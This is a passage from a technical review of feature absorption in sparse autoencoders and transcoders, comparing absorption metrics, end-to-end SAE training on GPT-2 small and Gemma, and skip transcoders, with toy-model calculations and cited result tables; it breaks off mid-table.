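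Small contributions can then raise the score without any absorption in the ordinary sense. Suppose the original activation contains 1 unit of "starts with S" and the main latent supplies 0.8. Dozens of unrelated latents together add 0.4 through slight overlaps with the probe direction, and others subtract 0.2. The reconstruction is exact, and the other latents make a net contribution of 0.2. But the formula drops the negative contributions, so the score is 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.33.

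### Sparser and wider dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

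Under the sparsity argument, absorption should be higher at low L0, because a tighter limit on firing latents makes each saved latent more valuable. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. With the same training objective, mean absorption fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

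Width probably matters because a latent for "short" has to exist before it can absorb anything. A wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents, and each can absorb the first-letter feature for its word.

In SAEBench, absorption depends on L0 and width in the same way, on a different measure and across more architectures. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on identical data. Absorption scores improved as L0 rose and worsened with width for every type, though only slightly for nested Matryoshka dictionaries. In Gemma Scope SAEs, scores kept worsening with width up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The score's missing filters probably don't explain the trend with L0, because when more latents fire, more should overlap with the probe by accident, which would make the score worse.

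In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tend to shift from high precision and low recall at a low L0 to low precision and high recall at a high L0. Raising L0 until absorption disappears would therefore give a detector with many false alarms. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

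SAEBench also measures downstream fidelity, using a metric called loss recovered. It compares two values of the model's next-token loss, one with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction and one with the activation set to zero. A perfect score means that using the reconstruction does not increase the model's original loss. As dictionaries got wider, loss recovered generally improved while absorption got worse. Gated SAEs also recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but had worse absorption scores. These dictionaries were not optimised for loss recovered, so the comparison does not test end-to-end training. But it is consistent with the two-feature calculation, in which downstream fidelity does not prevent absorption.

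A fair test of a training objective requires dictionaries with the same width and similar L0. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend training several SAEs for each method, with L0 between 20 and 200, to compare the methods across a range of sparsity levels.

### Where the measures disagree

Nearly all of this evidence comes from spelling. Dvořák also tested both measures on whether a token is capitalised. With the projection measure, a single latent outside the main set dominated the capitalisation direction by a factor of three in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation measure flagged none of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

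Gemma 2 9B answers the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so its zero absorption score does not come from an inability to do the task. The ablation measure can also detect absorption at the same layer and L0, where it gives a rate of 4.5% for spelling. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, so that accuracy fell to about 90%, the measured rate was still roughly 2% to 3%.

Dvořák concludes from this that the projection measure over-reports absorption relative to the ablation measure. The two measures do seem to disagree, but that doesn't show which one is wrong. A 16,000-latent SAE may well spread capitalisation over several latents, as the post suggests, and the ablation measure misses absorption that is shared among latents. The projection test in the post also differs from the published SAEBench score, which does not require one latent to dominate. The post is one person's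 work on one well-sampled property and one family of SAEs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% overlap slightly.

When Dvořák varied the model's accuracy on the first-letter task from 53% to 97%, the absorption found by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection figure stayed near 60% of candidate tokens. So when models are compared, an ablation-based rate may be low because a model is bad at the task, even if the dictionary has absorbed the feature.

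Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) provide stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, they removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. They then ran SAEBench on the compressed model with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the original model and the other on the compressed one. They report both the absorption fraction, which includes partial absorption, and a score for full absorption.

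| Dictionary at layer 12 | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, SAE from the original model | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Residual stream, SAE trained on the compressed model | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| MLP output, SAE from the original model | 0.345 | 0.041 |
| MLP output, SAE trained on the compressed model | 0.409 | 0.001 |

On the residual stream, the newly trained SAE has more than three times as much absorption by one score and about a hundredth as much by the other. A dictionary that spreads first-letter information thinly over many latents would produce this pattern, because the main latents would hold only part of the first-letter direction but no other latent would replace them completely. Whether such a dictionary is better depends on its use, since a detector only needs the main latent to fire, while an edit that removes the first letter needs the main latents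 to hold most of the direction.

The table also shows that these scores are easy to misread. The appendix in Gupte and colleagues' paper defines both scores as amounts of absorption, so lower is better. But the paper describes higher scores as better, which is true of the inverted figures in the SAEBench charts.

The benchmark's precision is also in doubt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench and helped implement its absorption score, tested how much the benchmark's measures vary at random on a fixed SAE, whether they agree with the truth on synthetic data, and whether they can distinguish stages of training. Two measures of how well an SAE separates concepts failed several of these tests, and according to the abstract, the others also have higher noise and weaker discrimination. A small difference in absorption between two SAEs is therefore weak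 evidence unless it persists across repeated evaluations.

Small models add a further difficulty. On Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, Karvonen and colleagues found quite different patterns in absorption and in the other measures that rely on labelled concepts. They attribute this to the model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. Much of the work on end-to-end SAEs uses GPT-2 small, which is a similar size.

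### Searching without labels

First letters are convenient because the labels can be read from each token's spelling. For a concept such as Alaska, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a feature for it or on which inputs the feature should be present. The LessWrong post that constructed an absorbed code with a bias of −1 also proposes a way to find absorption without labels.

The proposed method looks for pairs of latents that never fire on the same token but have similar effects on later computation, like the general latent and the latent for "short" in the absorbed code. It measures these effects by ablating each latent and recording the changes in the latents of a second SAE later in the model.

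Suppose the second SAE has one latent that responds to the parent and another that responds to the child. Ablating the general latent changes only the first of these, while ablating the latent for "short" changes both. If all the changes are equal in size, the two patterns of effects have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which would mark the pair as a candidate.

The calculation fails if the second SAE has absorbed the same feature. It then has one latent for "short" and another for the remaining S words. Ablating the first SAE's "short" latent affects only the second SAE's "short" latent, and ablating its general S latent affects only the second SAE's general S latent, so the similarity falls to zero. A method that relies on downstream effects therefore inherits any absorption in the dictionary used to describe them. The post expresses the hope that two SAEs would differ enough for this not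 to matter.

They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and it did not work. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated. Others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had already used about a million prompts. Still others were pairs of latents for single tokens that never occupy the same position but have similar effects on what follows, as might happen with "Barack" and "Obama". The similarity scores also did not form two groups, one with absorption and one without. They found apparent cases of absorption by hand at both ends of the range.

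More data might remove the coincidences, but any two alternatives with similar consequences, such as the single-token pairs, would still fit the description, whether or not one has absorbed part of the other. Ordinary feature splitting also fits it, since the latents for lower-case l and upper-case L fire on different tokens but indicate the same first letter.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a different clue to absorption, a mismatch between a child latent's encoder and decoder, but they caution that the mismatch may have other causes.

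### Scoring a dictionary with a different objective

Both absorption measures assume that the dictionary's directions match those in the network's activations. A local objective encourages this match, but an end-to-end SAE is freer to use other directions because its reconstruction only has to lead to the right output.

Suppose the original activations represent "starts with S" along $u$, but an end-to-end SAE writes it along another direction, $v$, and later layers respond to $v$ as they do to $u$. The probe learns $u$ from the original activations. If $u$ and $v$ are nearly at right angles, a parent latent that fires correctly on every S word contributes almost nothing along $u$. Most of the total along $u$ then comes from other latents that overlap with it by accident, so the SAEBench score indicates heavy absorption even though there is none.

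The ablation-based rate is liable to the opposite error. A latent for "short" that has absorbed $v$ may have a cosine with the probe below 0.025, in which case step 4 rejects it. There is also a subtler problem with adding back the reconstruction error. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, ablating it changes the model's activation from $a$ to

$$a - f_i d_i.$$

For an ordinary SAE with a small error, this removes something that $a$ contains, but for the end-to-end SAE in the example, it subtracts $v$ from an activation that contains $u$. The measured effect is accurate only if later layers respond to subtracting $v$ as they would to removing $u$.

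The first two steps of the absorption rate avoid these problems because they depend only on when latents fire. A researcher can still count the S words on which no main latent of an end-to-end SAE fires. To find out whether another latent has absorbed the feature, the researcher could train a second probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, which would estimate the direction that the dictionary writes.

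For a transcoder, the space in which the probe is trained also matters, because the same feature may have different directions in the MLP's input and output. Karvonen and colleagues specify a probe trained on residual-stream activations. The MLP's output has the same number of entries as the residual stream, so the formula still produces a score for a transcoder, but the score has a different meaning.

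Suppose the residual stream contains 10 units of "starts with S", and this MLP added only 1 of them. If the transcoder's main latents write 0.7 of that unit and other latents write 0.3, the score is 0.3. The score describes only how the transcoder divides up the MLP's 1 unit, not the other 9. The check that gives a score of zero when the main latents supply the whole direction also no longer serves its purpose, because no transcoder for this MLP could supply all 10 units.

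A probe trained on the MLP's output would make the comparison more direct, if the output contains enough first-letter information for a probe to find. Even with that probe, a skip transcoder's linear path can write part of the parent's direction without any latent firing, and neither $A$ nor $M$ in the SAEBench formula includes that part. A low score could then mean either that the latents separate the parent and child features correctly, or that the linear path writes what a latent would otherwise have absorbed.

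## End-to-end autoencoders on GPT-2 small and after

Braun and colleagues introduced the end-to-end SAE in 2024, shortly before Chanin and colleagues named absorption. Braun's team therefore looked for feature splitting in its dictionaries but did not measure absorption.

### Two losses

An end-to-end SAE has the usual encoder and decoder and the usual L1 penalty. Only the fidelity term differs. During training, Braun and colleagues insert the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ into the network in place of the activation $a$ and run the remaining layers on it with their weights frozen. They then compare the resulting next-token distribution $\hat{y}$ with the original distribution $y$, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero only when they are equal. The loss is

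$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

This loss does not require $\hat{a}$ to resemble $a$. The later layers might produce the right output through different computations, for example if a latent exploits a transformation that the network normally uses for something else. Consistent with this concern, the activations at every later layer were much further from the original ones with a KL-only SAE inserted than with a local SAE, even though the output distributions were similar.

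The second loss adds a term for those later activations. If the network has $L$ layers, the SAE sits at layer $l$, and $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still drop some of what the later layers do not use. With this loss, the errors in the later layers fell almost to those of a local SAE.

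### Squared error, weighted by sensitivity

The two-feature model showed that a fidelity term cannot distinguish between two codes that produce the same vector. But real dictionaries leave reconstruction errors, and an end-to-end loss penalizes these differently than a local loss does.

Let $e = \hat{a} - a$ be a small error. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering language models, gives the approximation

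$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small change in the activation alters the network's final representation, and $H$ describes how much a change in that representation alters the predicted probabilities. There is no term linear in $e$ because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the error is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that, for the same reason, the quadratic term is the exact second derivative at zero error.

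Squared error is the special case in which $G$ is twice the identity matrix, so an error of a given size adds the same loss in every direction. Under the KL divergence, an error adds more loss along directions to which the output is more sensitive. Errors along some directions add no loss, at least when they are small. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that moving an activation along these directions leaves the prediction locally unchanged, whereas standard SAEs are trained to reproduce them like any other direction.

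The approximation works well for errors the size of one latent. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes 303 ablations of single latents in a TopK SAE on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the ablations' effects on the output, compared with 0.896 for the size of the latent's activation. A rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, and the total error of a dictionary may be larger than the effect of removing one latent.

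### Three situations in the two-feature model

We can use the formula to work out which code an end-to-end loss favours when the network uses only some of the information in its activations. This is a calculation on the toy model, not a measurement. Let the parent's direction $u$ and the child's direction $c$ be at right angles, and let an error of size $x$ increase the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} g_u x^2$ along $u$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} g_c x^2$ along $c$. The sensitivities $g_u$ and $g_c$ are constant here, though in a real network they vary between inputs. The frequencies are the same as before, and the decoder columns have length one.

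The table lists the L1 cost of five codes, before weighting by $\lambda$, and whether each gives later layers everything they use.

| Code | L1 cost per input | Sufficient if later layers use only the parent | Only the child | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent latent for all parent inputs | 0.250 | Yes | No | No |
| Two latents that never fire together, both writing $u$ | 0.250 | Yes | No | No |
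| One child latent | 0.050 | No | Yes | No |
| Absorbed code | 0.271 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent-plus-child code | 0.300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that later layers do not use the child feature, so that $g_c = 0$. A single parent latent is then enough, and writing $c$ no longer lowers the loss. But the loss is the same if one latent fires when the parent is alone and another fires when the child is present, as long as both write $u$, because each input still activates one latent at the same strength. The latent labelled "starts with S" could therefore still fail to fire on "short", with another latent writing $u$ in its place. Merging the two latents would lower the loss only if latents were scarce.

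Even this tie requires the output to be completely insensitive to the child. If it is slightly sensitive, the latent for child inputs can write $u$ plus a small amount $y$ of $c$. The length of the written vector grows by only about $y^2/2$, while the fidelity loss falls in proportion to $y$, so some small value of $y$ always lowers the total. The gain on each child input is about

$$\frac{g_c^2}{2(\lambda + g_c)}.$$

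For $g_c = 0.1\lambda$ this is roughly $0.005\lambda$, or half a percent of the penalty for firing the parent latent once. Splitting the parent could still reduce the loss in a large dictionary with latents to spare, but in a smaller dictionary almost any other use of the latent would reduce the loss more. End-to-end training could plausibly reduce splitting in this way, by making it less useful to represent distinctions that the network barely uses, so that a limited number of latents go to other uses.

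If later layers don't use the parent instead, the parent latent drops out, because firing it adds to the penalty and improves nothing. The lowest-loss code has one latent for the child, which writes only $c$, because adding any part of $u$ would lengthen the vector for no benefit. Absorption disappears here because the dictionary no longer represents the parent.

The absorbed code keeps its advantage when later layers use both features, even if reconstruction is imperfect. On a child input, a single latent whose decoder points along the parent-plus-child code's output can produce the same vector, including any errors. Later layers then receive the same input, so the KL divergence is the same, but by the triangle inequality the L1 penalty is lower whenever the parent-plus-child code activates both latents. *C²R* (2026) states a lemma with the same conclusion for dictionaries of equal fidelity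 and extends it to TopK, although in the two-feature model the codes have equal loss if the TopK budget is large enough to allow either one.

An end-to-end loss might make absorption more complete. In partial absorption, the parent latent fires weakly to supply whatever part of $u$ the child's latent leaves out. Under the KL loss, this firing lowers the training objective only if $g_u$ times the missing amount exceeds $\lambda$. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, the missing amount was 0.22 when both features had strength 1. With the child's decoder held fixed, the parent latent would not fire in that case if $g_u$ were below about $4.5\lambda$.

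Which situation applies to first letters depends on the text. On a spelling prompt, Gemma 2 2B uses the general "starts with S" direction even for "short", and it presumably uses the word's identity elsewhere, so both features matter. But ordinary web text rarely requires a model to spell, so the average sensitivity to first letters may be low on the SAE's training text. If so, the loss would do little to preserve a general first-letter latent.

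The downstream reconstruction term makes the loss more like a local objective. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so an error introduced at layer 6 is still present at layer 7 unless something cancels it. The term therefore penalizes errors in directions that don't affect the model's output, and reconstructing a child feature may lower the loss even if the feature has no effect on the prediction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this term may encourage latents that matter less to the network's function.

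### The results at layer 6

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with all three losses on GPT-2 small, mainly on the residual stream before layer 6, using 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens from web pages. They measured fidelity by how much the network's next-token loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Live latents | Rise in next-token loss |
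|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL plus downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| Local, trained to be sparser | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| KL only, trained to be denser | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |

The main comparison is between the first three rows, which show a similar rise in loss. The local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents per token as the KL-only SAE to preserve the network's predictions equally well. Evidently, some of its active latents represent things that matter little to the output.

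The end-to-end SAEs also have fewer live latents in this comparison, as one would expect if they split fewer features. But at a similar L0, the KL-only SAE has more live latents than the local SAE (25,000 versus 21,000 in the last two rows of the table). The SAE with downstream reconstruction still has fewer, at 15,000.

Some of that reduction may come from the optimisation. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents in every type of SAE, with little loss of performance up to a point. They also noticed that SAEs with larger gradients during training tended to end up with fewer live latents. The SAE with downstream reconstruction had an average gradient about 27 times as large as the local SAE's. The experiment does not separate this effect from any tendency of the downstream objective itself to produce fewer, broader latents.

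### Does a lower cosine mean less splitting?

To look for splitting more directly, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other direction in the same dictionary. Latents that result from splitting tend to have similar directions, so a high average similarity would suggest a lot of splitting. The average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the KL-only end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction. Both gaps are far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

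Braun and colleagues call this measure a useful proxy for splitting, but it is a poor proxy for absorption. It does distinguish the two codes in the two-feature model, but Gemma's latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction, so its nearest neighbour in the dictionary could easily be some other latent. A dictionary could contain many such cases and still have well-separated directions.

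The measure can also fall without any change in which latents fire on which inputs. Suppose two latents each write one unit of $u$, plus an amount $t$ in a direction of their own that has no effect on the network's output. The cosine between them is $1/(1+t^2)$, and the L1 penalty for each grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. With $t = 0.5$, the cosine drops from 1 to 0.8 and the penalty rises by 12%, while the KL divergence stays the same. The L1 penalty discourages these additions, but a local objective discourages them much more strongly because they are reconstruction errors.

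The sizes of the two gaps fit this explanation. The downstream reconstruction term restricts the decoder's freedom, and the SAE trained with it has a gap to the local SAE only about a quarter as large as the KL-only SAE's gap of 0.166. If that whole 0.166 reflected less splitting, the KL-only SAE should have split far less than the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction, yet it has more live latents.

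Braun and colleagues also found that, within each type of SAE, the average similarity rose as the number of live latents fell. This is hard to reconcile with using similarity as a proxy for splitting, because smaller dictionaries should split less. In their appendix, they interpret the rise as a sign of less splitting, although elsewhere they interpret higher similarity as a sign of more. They suggest that similarity may depend more on sparsity or output performance than on the number of live latents.

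Two local SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar directions, as did two SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction, but two KL-only SAEs learned quite different ones. The firing patterns of the KL-only latents also overlap less across seeds, so the decoder's freedom cannot be the whole explanation. The KL loss alone seems to leave many dictionaries about equally good, although part of the case for looking downstream was that later layers would single out the network's own units. Agreement between seeds does not prove that a dictionary is right, since local SAEs agree with each other and still show absorption.

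### Broad and narrow latents for the same word

The most persuasive evidence of reduced splitting comes from what individual latents respond to. Braun and colleagues mapped the directions of the local SAE and the SAE with downstream reconstruction in two dimensions, with similar directions close together, and inspected several regions of the map.

In a region for the words "by" and "from", the local SAE's latents responded most strongly to narrow contexts such as "led by", "killed by" or "Posted by", while the other SAE's latents responded to the same words in a broad range of contexts. A region for "at" showed a similar difference. The toy calculation suggests this pattern for distinctions that only weakly affect later layers.

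The number of latents in these regions adds little to this evidence. The "by" and "from" region contains 31 latents from the local SAE and 20 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction, and the "at" region contains 19 and 11, respectively. The second SAE has a smaller dictionary overall, so each region takes up about the same share of both dictionaries.

In other regions, neither dictionary consistently has more latents. The local SAE has 67 latents in a region that promotes words such as "However" and "Furthermore" at the start of a new idea, while the SAE with downstream reconstruction has 3. A second region of apparently similar latents contains 8 and 19, respectively. For the token that separates documents, the local SAE has only 2 latents in the region inspected, while the SAE with downstream reconstruction has 48. The end-to-end dictionary therefore appears to split the document separator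 too finely, as the local dictionary may do with "by", unless the network treats those 48 cases differently.

Braun and colleagues also found a direction that the network barely uses. At layer 10, one region with no common meaning contained 593 latents from the local SAE but only 2 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The latents there all point away from the direction along which the activations vary most. When they replaced the activation's component along this direction with its value from another text, at every position after the first, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The local SAE reproduced this component accurately, but the end-to-end SAE mostly didn't at these positions, where the correlation between the component's input and output values was 0.26.

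This is an example of a downstream-aware loss dropping a direction that has almost no effect on the network. The weight on downstream reconstruction, $\beta$, was 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layer 6, which probably made the direction easier to drop. In most worrying cases of absorption, however, the network uses both parent and child.

These inspections don't show whether the broad latents fire everywhere they should, because people identified them by their strongest activations, which would not reveal any gaps. The lower L0 of the end-to-end SAEs is not evidence against absorption either. In local SAEs, absorption rises as L0 falls, with average rates of up to about 0.35 in the results that Shi and colleagues cite. The same sparsity pressure may favor absorption in an end-to-end SAE that needs only 27 latents per token, since absorption reduces the number of active latents.

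### Absorption scores after training on KL divergence

Researchers discussing absorption had suggested a follow-up comparing it in end-to-end SAEs. SAEBench did not make this comparison, since none of the seven SAE types that Karvonen and colleagues trained for the benchmark is end-to-end. However, a paper mainly about making end-to-end training more efficient does measure absorption directly.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested whether an SAE needs the KL divergence throughout training or only at the end. The end-to-end loss in this paper is

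$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ changes with every batch so that the two terms contribute equally. Karvonen credits this approach to Braun and colleagues, but it matches neither of their losses, because it includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. Their first loss has no reconstruction error and their second has only errors at later layers.

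The main comparison used SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each allowed 20, 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token. Some were trained with the combined loss on all 500 million tokens, and others with squared error on the first 475 million, followed by a fine-tune with the combined loss on the last 25 million. For all but the sparsest SAEs, the fine-tuned versions preserved the network's predictions at least as well as those trained end-to-end throughout, and took about half the time to train.

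On SAEBench, the SAEs trained end-to-end from start to finish did notably worse on feature absorption, even though their next-token losses were similar. They also did worse on RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, three measures of whether changing a few latents changes the intended concept. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs may find fundamentally different latents that affect the output in much the same way.

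This is better evidence on absorption than the GPT-2 experiments provide. It measures absorption directly, and the recipes had the same dictionary width, number of firing latents and training data, so these usual confounders cannot explain the result. The result also contradicts the hope that downstream training would reduce absorption. The toy calculation predicts that a downstream loss won't reduce absorption when the network uses both features, but it doesn't predict that absorption would get worse.

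Karvonen's explanation is that end-to-end training cannot shuffle activations from different texts, because the loss requires whole sequences. Neighbouring tokens therefore end up in the same batch, which makes the data in each batch correlated. But all the SAEs in the comparison, including those trained on squared error, received the data in the same order, so the explanation works only if correlated data harm KL training in particular. In a separate test, enlarging the batch from 2 sequences to 32 made only minor differences to the SAEBench results. But that test covered only the short fine-tune, so batch size might still matter over a full training run.

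The measure may be part of the explanation. If first letters rarely matter to predictions on ordinary text, the KL term gives their direction less weight than squared error does, and the SAE may not learn a clean first-letter latent. Many other latents would then supply what remains of the direction, and the SAEBench score would count them as absorbing. Counting how often the main first-letter latents fire on the words they should cover would test this conjecture. Karvonen suggests more broadly that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to the network's computation but harder to interpret with current measures. Because half the loss still rewards reproducing the original activation, these SAEs should at least write first letters in a direction closer to the probe's than a KL-only SAE would.

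### What a short fine-tune changes

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that much of the gain in fidelity is unrelated to how a dictionary divides up features. Fine-tuning an SAE on the combined loss removed 20% to 50% of the extra next-token loss caused by its reconstruction. Karvonen then restricted the fine-tune to a rank-2 update, in which the change to a weight matrix is built from only two directions, and still got more than half the benefit. An update that small could hardly undo absorption separately in thousands of pairs of latents. Adding a small linear layer after an unchanged SAE gave about 60% of the full benefit, and combining it with the fine-tune gave little more. Ordinary SAEs seem to share a simple error that several methods can correct.

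Fine-tuning had mixed effects on SAEBench results. In ReLU SAEs, it made single latents substantially better at identifying known concepts but worsened the removal of spurious correlations. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. Karvonen doesn't single out absorption among the measures that fine-tuning changed.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Chen, Engels and Tegmark kept the dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the language model with small updates, so that its output stayed close to the original when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. This reduced the extra next-token loss from using the reconstructions by 30% to 55% on Gemma Scope SAEs. Because the dictionaries did not change, better downstream fidelity does not by itself show that a dictionary has less absorption.

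There seems to be no published measurement of absorption for the two losses that Braun and colleagues proposed. Their GPT-2 SAEs are public, but the existing scores would be hard to apply to them. At layer 6, the KL-only SAE's reconstructions are on average only 31% as long as the original activations at positions after the first. This has little effect on the network's output because the residual stream is rescaled before each block. But latents whose contributions are all shrunk to about a third of their size would almost never meet the SAEBench condition for a score of zero. One could avoid this problem, and the weaker spelling of small models, by training SAEs with each loss on Gemma 2 2B, at a fixed number of firing latents, and counting the words on which the main first-letter latents fail to fire.

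## Transcoders on Pythia, Llama and Gemma

The training signal for an end-to-end SAE comes from the output of the whole network, while a transcoder's comes from a single component, usually the MLP in one layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models to trace circuits through MLPs. An SAE latent before an MLP affects an SAE latent after it through many neurons, and the strength of the effect varies with the input. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, and leaving attention aside, a latent's contribution to a later latent is simply its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

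A transcoder has to predict what the network does with an activation instead of reconstructing it, so one might hope that it would learn the network's own division into parent and child features, even though these transcoders were not trained to prevent absorption.

### Plain and skip transcoders

For an MLP input $x$, the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

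and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

A transcoder uses the same equations as an ordinary SAE but with a different target. Its encoder reads the MLP's input and its decoder is trained to match the MLP's output, so a latent may detect one direction and write a quite different one.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output. Their skip transcoder computes

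$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The TopK rule limits how many latents fire, but $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ contributes on every token. Skip transcoders include this term because a ReLU MLP acts as a linear map of fairly high rank within each region of its input space, and a handful of active latents cannot reproduce such a map. Both $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the average MLP output, so an untrained skip transcoder outputs that average for every token.

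### What the MLP does with the child

In the two-feature model, absorption still made the code sparser after the target changed. Let $u$ and $c$ again be the parent's and child's directions in the input. If the MLP writes $v_1$ when the parent is present and adds $v_2$ when the child is present too, the absorbed code needs one latent instead of two to write $v_1+v_2$ on a child input.

An MLP is nonlinear, so its responses need not add up like this, and the child's presence may change its response to the parent. The table shows four possibilities for a child input, assuming that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors and that decoder columns have length one. The L1 penalties are given before weighting. Like the rest of the reasoning about the toy model, they are calculations, not findings about trained transcoders.

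| MLP's output on a child input | Cost if the parent latent fires | Cost if it is silent | Is its silence an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$: the child makes no difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| $v_1 + v_2$: the child adds a response | 2.00 | 1.41 | Yes |
| $v_2$: the child's response replaces the parent's | 2.41 | 1.00 | No |
| $0$: the child cancels the parent's response | 2.00 | 0 | No |

If the child doesn't change the output, turning off the parent latent when the child is present doesn't lower the loss, because another latent has to write $v_1$ instead. The loss is then the same whether one latent covers all the parent's inputs or two latents divide them. If the child adds a response, the absorbed code has the lower loss, as before.

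The saving is largest in the last two rows, where the parent latent should not fire. The MLP does not write $v_1$ on those inputs, so if the latent fired, it would add $v_1$ to the output and another latent would have to cancel it. An SAE trained on the MLP's input has no such cases, because its input contains the parent's direction whenever the child is present. A gap in a transcoder latent is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the same gap in an SAE latent. Either gap is still a problem for anyone who wants a detector for words in S.

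### What the linear path can carry

The sparsity penalty does not apply to the linear path in a skip transcoder. If the MLP's response to the parent is linear, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can turn $u$ into $v_1$ on every input, and the dictionary needs a latent only for the child. That latent should write only $v_2$, because $v_1$ is already in the output and writing it again would be an error. So the objective now penalises a merged child latent, which no fidelity term did in the earlier calculations. But the dictionary avoids absorption only by having no parent latent, so it would not contain a "starts with S" latent.

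In the two-feature model, the linear path can reproduce all four rows of the table without any latent firing, because a linear map can send $u$ to $v_1$ and $c$ to whatever the child adds or removes. Real MLPs leave a remainder, because their responses are not linear in general and because one linear map cannot treat more features independently than its input has dimensions. The latents have to supply this remainder, and the table applies to it as it did to the MLP's full output. If the remainder includes the same response to the parent with and without the child, plus a response to the child, merging the two responses still saves a latent.

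Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a model of the residual stream after the MLP. This changes the dictionary's output but not when its latents fire, so any gaps in their firing remain.

### Absorption in 18 layers

Paulo and colleagues also ran the SAEBench absorption test. They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLPs of Pythia-160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and plain transcoders on those of Pythia-160M only. Each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, with squared error as the only loss and TopK as the only source of sparsity. They set $k$, the number of active latents per token, to 32, 64 or 128, but the absorption tables do not give $k$ or the dictionary size. All figures below are percentages, and a lower absorption score is better.

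| Model and layer | SAE absorption | Skip transcoder absorption | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 | 16.5 | 67.1 |
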